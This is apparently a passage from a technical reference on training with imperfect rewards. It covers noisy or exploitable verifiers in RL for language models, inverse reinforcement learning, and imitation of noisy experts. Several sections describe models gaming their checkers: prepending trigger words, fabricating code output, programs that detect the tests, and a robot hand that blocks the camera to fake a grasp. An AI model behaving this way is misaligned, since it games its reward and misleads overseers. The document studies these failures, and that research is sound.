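For agents that take many steps, the frequencies must include the situations the agent ends up in as well as its choices in each one. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, the observed reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step left patients, over time, with blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The base policy had a true score of −72.6 (all scores are in thousands), and training without any penalty lowered it to −599. Training with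 a KL penalty on individual actions gave −73.4, no better than the base policy. A χ² penalty on situations and actions together raised the score to −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward.

In a language-model test, where each answer is a single step and a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, the χ² and KL penalties gave similar results. The χ² penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base model. Both penalties were scored at the strength that gave the highest true reward, and a developer who sees only the observed reward could not choose the strength this way.

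## Training language models against an imperfect automatic checker

Automatic checkers make mistakes in both directions. A program that compares a model's final answer with an answer key may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2", and a set of unit tests may accept a program with a bug that none of the tests triggers. Two numbers describe how often this happens. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Their difference,

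J = TPR − FPR,

is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that tosses a coin, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. (J is the same number as the 1 − m − f in the classical loss correction.)

### Why the sign of J matters

Developers often train reasoning models with a *group-normalised* method such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the checker scores each answer 1 (accepted) or 0 (rejected). An answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If the checker accepts two answers out of eight, those two each have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each have −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

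Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where this leads if the checker makes its mistakes at random. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly. The average score is then

TPR × (1 − p) + FPR × p = TPR − Jp.

Right answers score TPR on average, which is Jp above the overall average. Wrong answers score FPR, which is J(1 − p) below it. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores, right answers therefore have an average advantage that is J/σ higher than that of wrong answers. In the simplest case, where the model chooses between one right and one wrong answer, p changes at the rate

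−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything in this formula except J is positive. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out, and if it is below zero, they take over. At exactly zero, training has no direction.

The size of J affects only the speed of training, but the difference can be large. Late in training, the error shrinks like 1/t² after t steps if the checker accepts every right answer, and like 1/t if it sometimes rejects one. At the slower rate, reducing the error a hundredfold takes a hundred times as many steps, instead of ten times as many. Training also can't start if p is exactly 1, because the model never writes a right answer for the checker to reward.

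Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems. They randomly flipped the unit tests' results and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | Right answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
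| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The model got worse below the threshold and better above it, as predicted. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so it is unknown whether the noisy runs would eventually have reached 20.8%.

The two settings with J = 0.3 gave different results, and the formula may explain why. For a question that the model gets right 13% of the time, J/σ is about 1.6 when the checker makes only false negatives (rejecting right answers) and about 0.7 when it makes only false positives (accepting wrong ones). At that accuracy, false positives slow learning more than false negatives do.

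These runs had no KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. With one, the theory predicts that the share of wrong answers settles between 0 and 1, below its starting level if J is positive and above it if J is negative. The size of J, as well as its sign, then affects the final accuracy.

### A wrong answer that always passes

The theory assumes that the checker accepts all wrong answers equally often. The following calculation, which is this reference's own, drops that assumption.

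Suppose a checker has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, so J is 0.7. At first, half of the model's answers are right. Another 10% are wrong answers that always pass, such as programs that detect the tests and print the expected output. The remaining 40% are ordinary wrong answers, which never pass.

Training soon eliminates the ordinary wrong answers. The remaining wrong answers always pass the checker, so the FPR is now 1 and J is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. By Rad and colleagues' formula, the share of right answers then falls toward zero.

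The table follows a simplified form of training, in which the model learns in each round to imitate those of its answers that passed.

| Rounds | Right answers | Wrong answers that always pass | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 55% |
| 1 | 82% | 18% | 92% |
| 10 | 64% | 36% | 94% |
| 20 | 38% | 62% | 96% |
| 50 | 3% | 97% | 99.7% |

Accuracy rises sharply at first, so an early test would suggest that training is working. The acceptance rate rises throughout. If the checker accepted every right answer, J would fall to 0 instead of −0.1. Training would then no longer favour right answers over the wrong answers that pass, but right answers would not disappear.

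### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a checker that was perfect except for one chosen flaw. In one run it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and in another any answer containing "python". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports resulting accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker.

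When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of its answer and otherwise reasoned as before. It stopped improving once nearly every answer passed, because answers with equal scores have no advantage over each other. When the word was "python", the model wrote code for the sum and made up the output because it couldn't run the code, so training rewarded a habit that produces wrong answers.

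Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token triggers and found that the outcome depended largely on how common answers with the trigger were at the start and whether they were usually better or worse than average. If they were common and usually worse, accuracy collapsed. If they were usually better, the trigger spread and accuracy levelled off too early. If they were rare and usually worse, the trigger tended to disappear, because the model learned to avoid those answers before it could exploit the trigger.

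J at the start of training doesn't capture any of this. In one test, the checker accepted answers close to the right number. Accepting errors in only one direction, either too high or too low, halved the range of wrong answers that passed and so improved the initial J. But final accuracy was lower, probably because the model learned to overshoot or undershoot.

Systematic false negatives did less harm. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model, from the Qwen family, learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic as usual, but later. But if the checker rejects every answer to some type of question, the model learns nothing from those questions.

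A real checker may not have a flaw that is so easy to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks, once with the roughly three tests supplied for each task and once with about a hundred extra tests per task instead. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On new tasks, though, the two versions differed by only 0.20 points, less than the 1.5 points that the analysis plan had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss.

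About half of the rewarded false positives were real bugs. The model had already made the same mistakes before training, and their share did not grow even when training was extended from 400 to 800 steps. These bugs were ordinary mistakes on particular tasks and shared no trick that the model could apply everywhere. But a larger model might find more to exploit.

### What the training record cannot show

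*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a version of the two-world argument for checkers. Training runs the same way whether or not some accepted answers are wrong, because the checker's verdicts are the same in both cases. The complete record of answers, scores and model parameters therefore can't show whether any accepted answers are wrong, let alone which ones. So no adjustment based on this record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking the loss of correct answers.

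In one experiment, a small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the checker checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt also contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After ordinary training, 99.4% of the model's answers passed the checker, but only 2.2% were right.

Moya and colleagues audited a random quarter of the accepted answers to find out which were wrong, then adjusted training to make those errors less likely without slowing the rise in acceptance. The model then got 95.2% of answers right. Auditing every accepted answer raised this only to 97.2%, perhaps because the planted errors were so alike that a few examples were enough to suppress them all. The formal guarantee requires the audits to cover every error that the model might get accepted.

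Egashira and colleagues also tried a trusted source of feedback by replacing the flawed checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. When accuracy would otherwise have levelled off, using the perfect checker at one step in ten prevented most of the loss. Preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

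### Wrong answer keys

A checker can also be wrong because its answer key is. Suppose the answer to a question is 15 and the key says 17. The checker then rejects every right answer, so on this question the TPR is 0 and J = −FPR. If 30% of the model's wrong answers are 17, J is −0.3, and training teaches the model to answer 17. A good average doesn't prevent this. If 5% of all keys are wrong in this way and the checker makes no other mistakes, the average J is about 0.94, but it is still −0.3 on each of the affected questions. (This calculation is also this reference's own.)

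If the answer key wrongly lists 17 and the model never answers 17, all its answers score 0 and it learns nothing from the question. Yang and colleagues call a wrong key *active* if the model can produce the wrong answer and *inactive* if it cannot.

The calculation treats each question separately, but a model uses the same parameters for all of them, so what it learns from one question can help with another. Yang and colleagues trained a model on questions, half of which had wrong answer keys. At first, the model's most common answer became correct more often on both halves, and about equally fast. Later, accuracy on the questions with wrong keys fell behind.

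Yang and colleagues used this early progress to repair the keys. Their method replaces a key with the model's most common answer if that answer has stayed the same over time and its share has been growing. With half of the keys wrong and inactive, this raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 36.1 to 44.9. Without the repair, the model scored 44.5 when only a tenth of the keys were wrong. The supporting proof assumes that the model is initially more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one in the key, which is least plausible for hard questions.

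### The dispute over robustness

In 2025, several papers reported that models learn well from very bad rewards, and Gupta and Joshi describe two of them. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. True rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and another Qwen model still reached 72.0% on the same benchmark, compared with 75.9% without flips.

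Shao and colleagues had also trained on answer keys that were supposed to be entirely wrong, and accuracy came within 5% of that from correct keys. The wrong keys were a model's own answers that had been marked incorrect. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined a sample of 20 and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers and the original key listed only one. In other cases the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form.

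Zhu and Kang then asked a stronger model, GPT-5 Pro, to list every valid answer to each problem, and removed the "wrong" keys that matched one, which made up 16.4% of the data. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest, and its accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than with correct keys, depending on the benchmark. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Replacing the keys with random numbers pushed accuracy below its starting level. That fits the calculation above, since a random key almost never rewards a right answer but sometimes rewards a wrong one.

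Human mistakes did similar damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 items by hand from a popular dataset for turning questions into database queries and found that 372 (62%) were wrong. Five large models trained on the original items were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. A version of the classical loss correction adapted to reinforcement learning did not reliably help. It also failed on the mathematics problems, even when given the true noise rate, presumably because it assumes that errors don't depend on the question.

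Other results from the same spring were more encouraging. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems and inverted every score in some groups of answers. With 20% of groups inverted, the model's average reward on validation problems stayed within one percentage point of its level with no inversion, although the confidence interval included a loss of 2.9 points. The loss was about two points at 30%, and performance dropped substantially at 40%.

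Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced some correct answer keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with up to 70% of the keys corrupted. With 50% corrupted, a Qwen model did worse on graph puzzles, which are rare in training text, and Llama models did worse in mathematics and science.

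### How far the findings fit together

Part of the disagreement is about the type of noise. Plesner and colleagues redrew their errors at random each time a question came up. Inverting a group's scores exactly reverses its advantages, so if this happens with probability e, the average advantage is multiplied by 1 − 2e and keeps its sign as long as e is below 1/2. Training on the question can recover from that, as the theory predicts for a positive J. A wrong answer key produces the same error every time, so repetition does not average it out. Plesner and colleagues note that their noise does not represent a checker's permanent blind spots.

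The way a checker's errors are spread within a group of answers to the same question also matters. At a noise rate of 10%, Plesner and colleagues got a best reward of 0.891 when they inverted the verdicts on whole groups and 0.864 when they inverted those on individual answers, compared with 0.900 without noise. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) looked for correlated errors in 24,998 groups of answers from real models. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on answers to the same question, though some of it may only reflect how hard the question is.

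The type of noise cannot explain why Rahman and colleagues were more optimistic than Zhu and Kang, since both used a model's own mistakes as keys. One difference is that Rahman and colleagues counted 70% corruption as "tolerated" if a model still improved on its starting point, whereas Zhu and Kang compared models with those trained on correct keys, and found that they already scored 1.5 points lower at 10% corruption. A model can improve on its starting point and still do worse than it would have with correct keys. Also, if some of the frequent "wrong" answers in the study by Rahman and colleagues were right, as 16.4% were in the older dataset, the true level of corruption was below 70%.

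The base model matters too. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast with right and wrong answer keys, which suggests that it was memorising the answers. Its reasoning often did not support its final answer. When they first trained a small Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and on worked solutions, reinforcement learning improved it even with 70% of the keys corrupted. Apparent robustness to bad feedback may therefore come mostly from what the model already knew.

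That may also be why random rewards work at all. A coin toss has a J of 0, so the theory predicts no improvement. Right answers hidden among the wrong keys can't explain the gain either, because a coin toss ignores the key. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not a Llama model. It suggests this is because the Qwen model had seen the test problems before. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to shortcuts through memorised answers.

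Shao and colleagues argued that GRPO favours whatever the model already tends to do because it *clips* its updates, limiting how far one step can change an answer's probability. Other researchers disagree. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are, and reports that its training data did not overlap with Qwen's. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train a model called OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The same pattern appeared in a Llama model, so it is not unique to Qwen.

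Neither J nor memorisation accounts for every failure. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards, even though J was 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning. Gupta and Joshi also point out that no comparable theory exists for errors a model can learn to exploit. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, which has tolerated bad rewards best.

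## Inferring what people want from what they do

The writer of a restaurant guide could watch where people eat instead of reading reviews. A diner who walks past three restaurants every evening to reach a fourth presumably prefers the fourth. *Inverse reinforcement learning* applies this idea by inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Engineers use inverse reinforcement learning for tasks such as driving, where they can record skilled people but can't write down everything those people care about. Biologists use it to study animals.

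The target is the person's reward function, and the feedback is their behaviour. To infer the reward function from the behaviour, the learner needs a *behavioural model*, an assumed rule linking people's rewards to their actions. The simplest model is that people always do what is best for them. Even if that were exactly true, behaviour would not fully determine the reward function.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

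Some differences between reward functions are harmless because they never affect what anyone does. As in RLHF, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change behavior. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) proved that this holds in every environment, and that it also holds for multiplying every reward by a positive number, which only changes the units, as from dollars to cents. An agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states therefore behaves exactly like one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

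A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so no behaviour in any number of environments can rule it out. Amin and Singh exclude it by assumption, requiring a method to be right only about agents that care about something.

Other differences do matter, but a single environment may not reveal them. Suppose a diner always picks an Italian restaurant over a Thai one and a burger bar. She may like the Thai restaurant almost as much as the Italian one, or she may hate it. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. These functions are the solutions to a set of linear inequalities, each requiring the chosen action to be at least as good as some alternative. There are usually infinitely many solutions.

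Each new environment adds inequalities. Amin and Singh proved that a learner who can set up any environment needs only a logarithmic number of them to remove all of this ambiguity. Gambles show why so few can be enough. Suppose the Italian restaurant is worth 1 to the diner and the burger bar 0, and she must choose between the Thai restaurant for certain and a 50% chance of the Italian one, with burgers otherwise. If she takes the Thai restaurant, it is worth more than 0.5 to her, and the next gamble can offer a 75% chance. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so ten choices narrow it to about a thousandth. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2021 result by Cao and colleagues that combining environments also helps with agents that choose partly at random.

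But the ten answers can be trusted only if the diner gambles sensibly. If she overestimates small chances, for instance, the learner will get the same wrong value every time.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a learner can find out about a person's preferences if it doesn't know how rational the person is. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns reward functions into policies, so the person's policy is π = p(R). The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, habits and mistakes. They assume the learner already knows π perfectly, so it can predict what the person would do in any situation and only has to split π into a planner and a reward function.

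"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The one-line proof lets p be the planner that produces π whatever reward it receives.

Suppose Maria eats at the burger bar every evening. She may love burgers. She may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. Or she may hate burgers and always choose what she hates. Her behaviour fits all three explanations equally well, even the absurd last one. Observing her in more environments doesn't help, because a planner, the rule that turns her preferences into actions, covers what she would do in all of them. Asking Maria doesn't help either unless the learner assumes something about her answers, since answering is also behaviour.

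The learner is therefore in the same position as an agent whose rewards may be corrupt in any way, and Armstrong and Mindermann borrow the "no free lunch" theorem for such agents. Whatever an assistant does for Maria, some reward function fits her behaviour and makes the assistant's regret at least half of the worst possible.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They found three absurd explanations that are almost as simple as any explanation can be.

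| Planner | Reward | What it means for Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and eats burgers anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | She wants to avoid exactly what she does |

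Each explanation in the table is nearly as simple as the simplest one that fits Maria's behaviour. The shortest program for a planner and reward that fit her behaviour can be made to produce π by adding one instruction, "apply the planner to the reward". The shortest program for π is therefore at most slightly longer than that program, and each explanation in the table adds only a few more instructions to π.

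The true explanation also has an opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with each reward what p would do with the negative of that reward. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Inserting two minus signs takes very little code, so the true explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. An assistant that settled on the opposite would seek out whatever Maria most wants to avoid. More observation can't correct the mistake, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

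The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the program for the true explanation is a single "0" and every other explanation takes millions of symbols. A preference for short programs would then lead to the truth, but designing such a language requires already knowing the true explanation. Switching between two languages changes program lengths by at most some constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to languages in which a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward or inserting a minus sign, have short programs. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition.

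Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the indifferent explanation also does well on measures that count a program's running time. The other two explanations also do well on these measures if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails too, because each explanation in the table has either a very simple planner or a very simple reward.

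They also argue that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, but this is a conjecture. They reason that it must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But an explanation can be complicated and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. If Maria's behaviour comes from goals and imperfect planning, the shortest program for π might have to contain both, and then the absurd explanations would be slightly longer than the true one.

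A similar argument would seem to undermine physics. "The universe began empty, and the law of nature is that everything happens exactly as it did" fits all observations, yet preferring simple laws has served physicists well. Neither objection rules out the opposite of the true explanation, though, because the opposite's simplicity does not depend on the conjecture. Physicists can also test their laws by their predictions, whereas predicting Maria's behaviour perfectly would not settle what an assistant should bring her for dinner.

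### Assuming how people choose

A learner therefore needs assumptions about people that it cannot get from watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, because they determine what counts as a mistake. The theorem applies to human observers too, yet people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann argue from this that people must share some of these assumptions.

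Most methods assume a fixed behavioural model. The usual one is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ). Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking the action, and β measures how reliably they choose the better option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula used in RLHF, so an option better by one point is chosen 73% of the time.

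Under this model, occasional mistakes are informative. If a diner picks the Italian restaurant on 73% of evenings and the Thai one on the rest, the learner can infer that the Italian restaurant is one point better. If she always picks the Italian one, the learner can infer only that she prefers it, not by how much. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds something similar for people who are still learning what is best for them. If the learner assumes only that the people's average regret approaches zero, it can infer only their preferred action in each situation. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, it can also limit the error in the inferred rewards, depending on how often the people visited each situation.

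But the model treats all mistakes as random. Suppose Maria wants to eat healthily but gives in to temptation and has a burger instead of salad on 73% of evenings. The learner will infer that burgers are worth one point more to her than salad, and more observations will only strengthen that inference. Researchers have therefore built models of particular habits, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards or avoiding risk. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models caused large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced them.

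A learner can also try to infer the planner from tasks where the reward is known. If someone pays Maria to find the cheapest meal in town, her failures show how she plans. The known rewards then serve as trusted data. This method assumes she makes the same mistakes when she chooses her own dinner. She may not, because temptation plays no part in finding a low price.

The learner can also assume that people are nearly rational. It starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it until it fits the observed behaviour. The anti-greedy planner is very far from that starting point, so the learner is unlikely to settle on it. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early version of this approach promising. In 2019, Shah and colleagues learned the planner and the reward in separate steps. Skalse and Abate report that Shah's group concluded this is difficult in practice.

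Looking inside a person's head would provide another kind of evidence. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. These two rewards are exact opposites, but they lead to the same action.

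If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. But the observer would have to assume that a variable named "probability of winning" represents that probability, and a human brain has no named variables.

### Testing people instead of watching them

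Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied whether an AI system can detect that a user is biased by interfering with what the user experiences. In their model, the user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail with unknown probabilities. The user has a range of beliefs about each option's success rate, draws one plausible rate per option from those beliefs, and picks the option with the highest draw. The AI system sees the choices but not the outcomes.

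A biased user misperceives some outcomes. Say the user sees a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. If an option really succeeds with probability μ, the user sees it succeed with probability

uμ + v(1 − μ).

An unbiased user in a world where the options really had these success rates would have the same experiences and make the same choices. The system therefore can't distinguish the two users, however many choices it observes. In simulations, classifiers trained on up to 800 choices per user were right 50% of the time.

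How much this matters depends on the bias. Suppose two restaurants serve good meals 80% and 40% of the time, and the user perceives a good meal as good with probability u and a bad meal as good with probability v. If u = 0.2 and v = 0.8, the user perceives 32% of meals as good at the better restaurant and 56% at the worse one, and will come to prefer the worse one. A system that assumes the user chooses the better restaurant will then recommend the wrong one. But if u is greater than v, the user still ranks the restaurants correctly, and the system's recommendation will be right.

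Biechy and colleagues then considered *confirmation bias*, in which a user who is confident in an option tends to see its failures as successes. The system can test for this bias by making the option fail on purpose, because an unbiased user soon gives up on it while a biased user keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row made the two users' choices almost completely different, although the proof guarantees this only after 260. When the system never forced a choice and interfered only if the user picked the option on their own, the same separation took 27 rounds.

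The same test can fail for a user with fixed misperceptions. If v = 0, the user overlooks some successes but recognises every failure, so forced failures affect this user just as they affect an unbiased one. The test therefore depends on an assumption about the type of bias. The users in the test are also simulated. Biechy and colleagues note that few real people would put up with 16 failures in a row, and they want a strict ban on making up outcomes.

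A system that can change people's behaviour can also create misleading evidence about what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann mention manipulative advertisements. If a system shows them and then learns from what people buy, it will conclude that people really like the products. Knowing the right reward does not fully prevent interference. If someone makes mistakes, a system that only maximises their reward gains by taking over their decisions.

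### How wrong the behavioural model may be

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters how much error a learner can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the three most common models. Their learner is given the person's whole policy and infers a reward that would produce it under the assumed model. They count the inference as successful if the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

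| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| People always act optimally | None | None, and even a correct model does not give the ranking |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the best action in each situation is still the most likely one | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy (people also value keeping their actions varied) | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on variety |

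Assuming Boltzmann rationality therefore allows for far more mistakes than assuming that people always act optimally. If Maria chose salad on 51% of evenings, whatever her reasons, the learner would correctly infer her best policy. But this guarantee holds only where people usually do what is best for them, so it doesn't cover Maria, who has burgers on most evenings.

These results also assume that the learner knows the person's *discount factor*, the number that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. A learner with the wrong discount factor can mistake a person's patience for a stronger liking for the delayed reward. Suppose a takeaway is worth 10 points to Maria and a meal at a brasserie is worth 15. She chooses a takeaway tonight as often as a tasting menu with a 30-day waiting list. Her discount factor is 0.99 per day, so the tasting menu must be worth 10/0.99³⁰ = 13.5 points.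 A learner that assumes 0.98 gets 10/0.98³⁰ = 18.3. If a table for the tasting menu becomes free tonight, this learner will book it, although Maria would rather go to the brasserie.

Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that a nearly correct discount factor need not lead to nearly correct results, although they had presumed in 2023 that it would. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the two rank all policies identically and 1 means they are opposites. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one. At 0.5, two rewards have almost nothing in common. This result holds even if the learner sees the person's complete policy, as long as actions affect what happens next.

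The reason is that some changes to a reward have no effect on behaviour at one discount factor but a large effect at another. Assign any number Φ(s) to each situation s, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the person's discount factor. Along any path these additions cancel out, except for −Φ at the starting point, which the person cannot influence. So the person behaves the same way whatever the numbers are. At a different discount factor g, every move leaves a remainder of (γ − g)Φ(s′). The numbers Φ can be as large as one likes, so the remainder can outweigh the true rewards however close g is to γ.

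Being wrong about the *dynamics*, the probabilities of what happens after each action, causes the same problem. Suppose a popular restaurant is full one evening in ten, and going there is worth 9 points to Maria on average. She might get 10 points from a meal and nothing from being turned away, or nothing from a meal and 90 points from being turned away. Both average 9, so she behaves the same way in either case. But if the restaurant is full two evenings in ten, the averages are 8 and 18. A learner that has the odds wrong, or uses the inferred reward in a city with different odds, may therefore send her to restaurants that will turn her away.

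These are worst cases, and a learner can avoid some of them by assuming more about the reward. It can reasonably assume, for example, that Maria doesn't enjoy being turned away. Skalse and Abate point out that if only a single event carries any reward, an error in the discount factor doesn't change which policies are best.

Skalse and Abate also proved that small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the reward, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. But their proof relies on people who are almost indifferent. Someone who chooses burgers 50.1% of the time has the opposite preference to someone who chooses them 49.9% of the time, and a learner can easily confuse the two. People with such weak preferences are probably rare.

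### Copying an expert who makes random mistakes

Many learners use *imitation learning*, copying behaviour directly instead of inferring a reward. For example, AI developers often train a language model to imitate a stronger one. A perfect copy would also repeat the expert's mistakes, so Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, asked when a learner can copy the actions the expert intended. They applied Huber's contamination model to every step, so the expert takes the intended action with probability 1 − η and an action from some noise distribution with probability η.

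Long tasks are hard to learn from recordings of such an expert, even if the learner knows η and the noise distribution. A recording of H steps is free of noise with probability (1 − η)^H, and after a mistake, the rest of the recording may show situations that the intended behaviour would never have led to. Sriraman and colleagues proved that the number of recordings needed can grow like 1/(1 − η)^H. When η is 5%, that factor is about 170 for 100 steps and about 10²² for 1,000 steps.

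The learner does much better if it can act itself and ask the expert at each step what to do next. The expert's answers are just as noisy, but one bad answer no longer ruins the rest of the attempt. The number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with H.

If the learner doesn't know how the noise behaves, it may be unable to identify the intended behaviour. Suppose the expert turns left 60% of the time at a junction and right 40%. Left could be correct, with 40% of the actions being noise that always goes right, or right could be correct, with 60% being noise that always goes left.

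Sriraman and colleagues restored learning with three assumptions: the intended action in each situation is always the same, the noise picks no single action with a probability above ρ, and η is not too high. The intended action then has a probability of at least 1 − η, and any other action has at most ηρ. The intended action is therefore the most common one if

η(1 + ρ) < 1.

If the noise always picks the same wrong action, ρ is 1 and η must be below 50%. If the noise is spread evenly over 100 actions, ρ is 0.01 and η can be as high as 99%. With these assumptions and the chance to ask questions, the number of attempts needed doesn't depend on the length of the task.

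Typing errors fit these assumptions well, but most human biases don't. Whenever Maria gives in to temptation, she goes to the same burger bar, so ρ is close to 1. Because she also gives in on more than half of all evenings, this method would copy her habit.

One experiment trained small models to add 31 numbers step by step, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. The expert had a 20% chance of making a mistake at each step, and after its first mistake it produced only noise. Some models worked through the problems themselves, always taking the step to which they assigned the highest probability, and asked the expert about each step. These models learned to solve the task perfectly. Models trained by standard methods learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the expert.

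In another experiment, the expert was a language model that normally solved about 60% of a set of school mathematics problems, but the researchers made its choice of words so random that it solved none. One version of the method still taught a smaller model to solve some of the problems, while the standard methods taught it to solve none. Evidently, the expert's answers about single steps still contained useful information even though its complete solutions were always wrong.

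## Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched the hand on video and sometimes gave it credit for grasping the ball when it was only between the ball and the camera. They knew what they wanted, and their choices made sense given what they believed, but the video misled them.

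When nobody knows how rational a person is, their behaviour is consistent with any preferences. In this section, we assume that evaluators choose by a known rule and examine what goes wrong if they don't see everything.

### From a full view to a partial one

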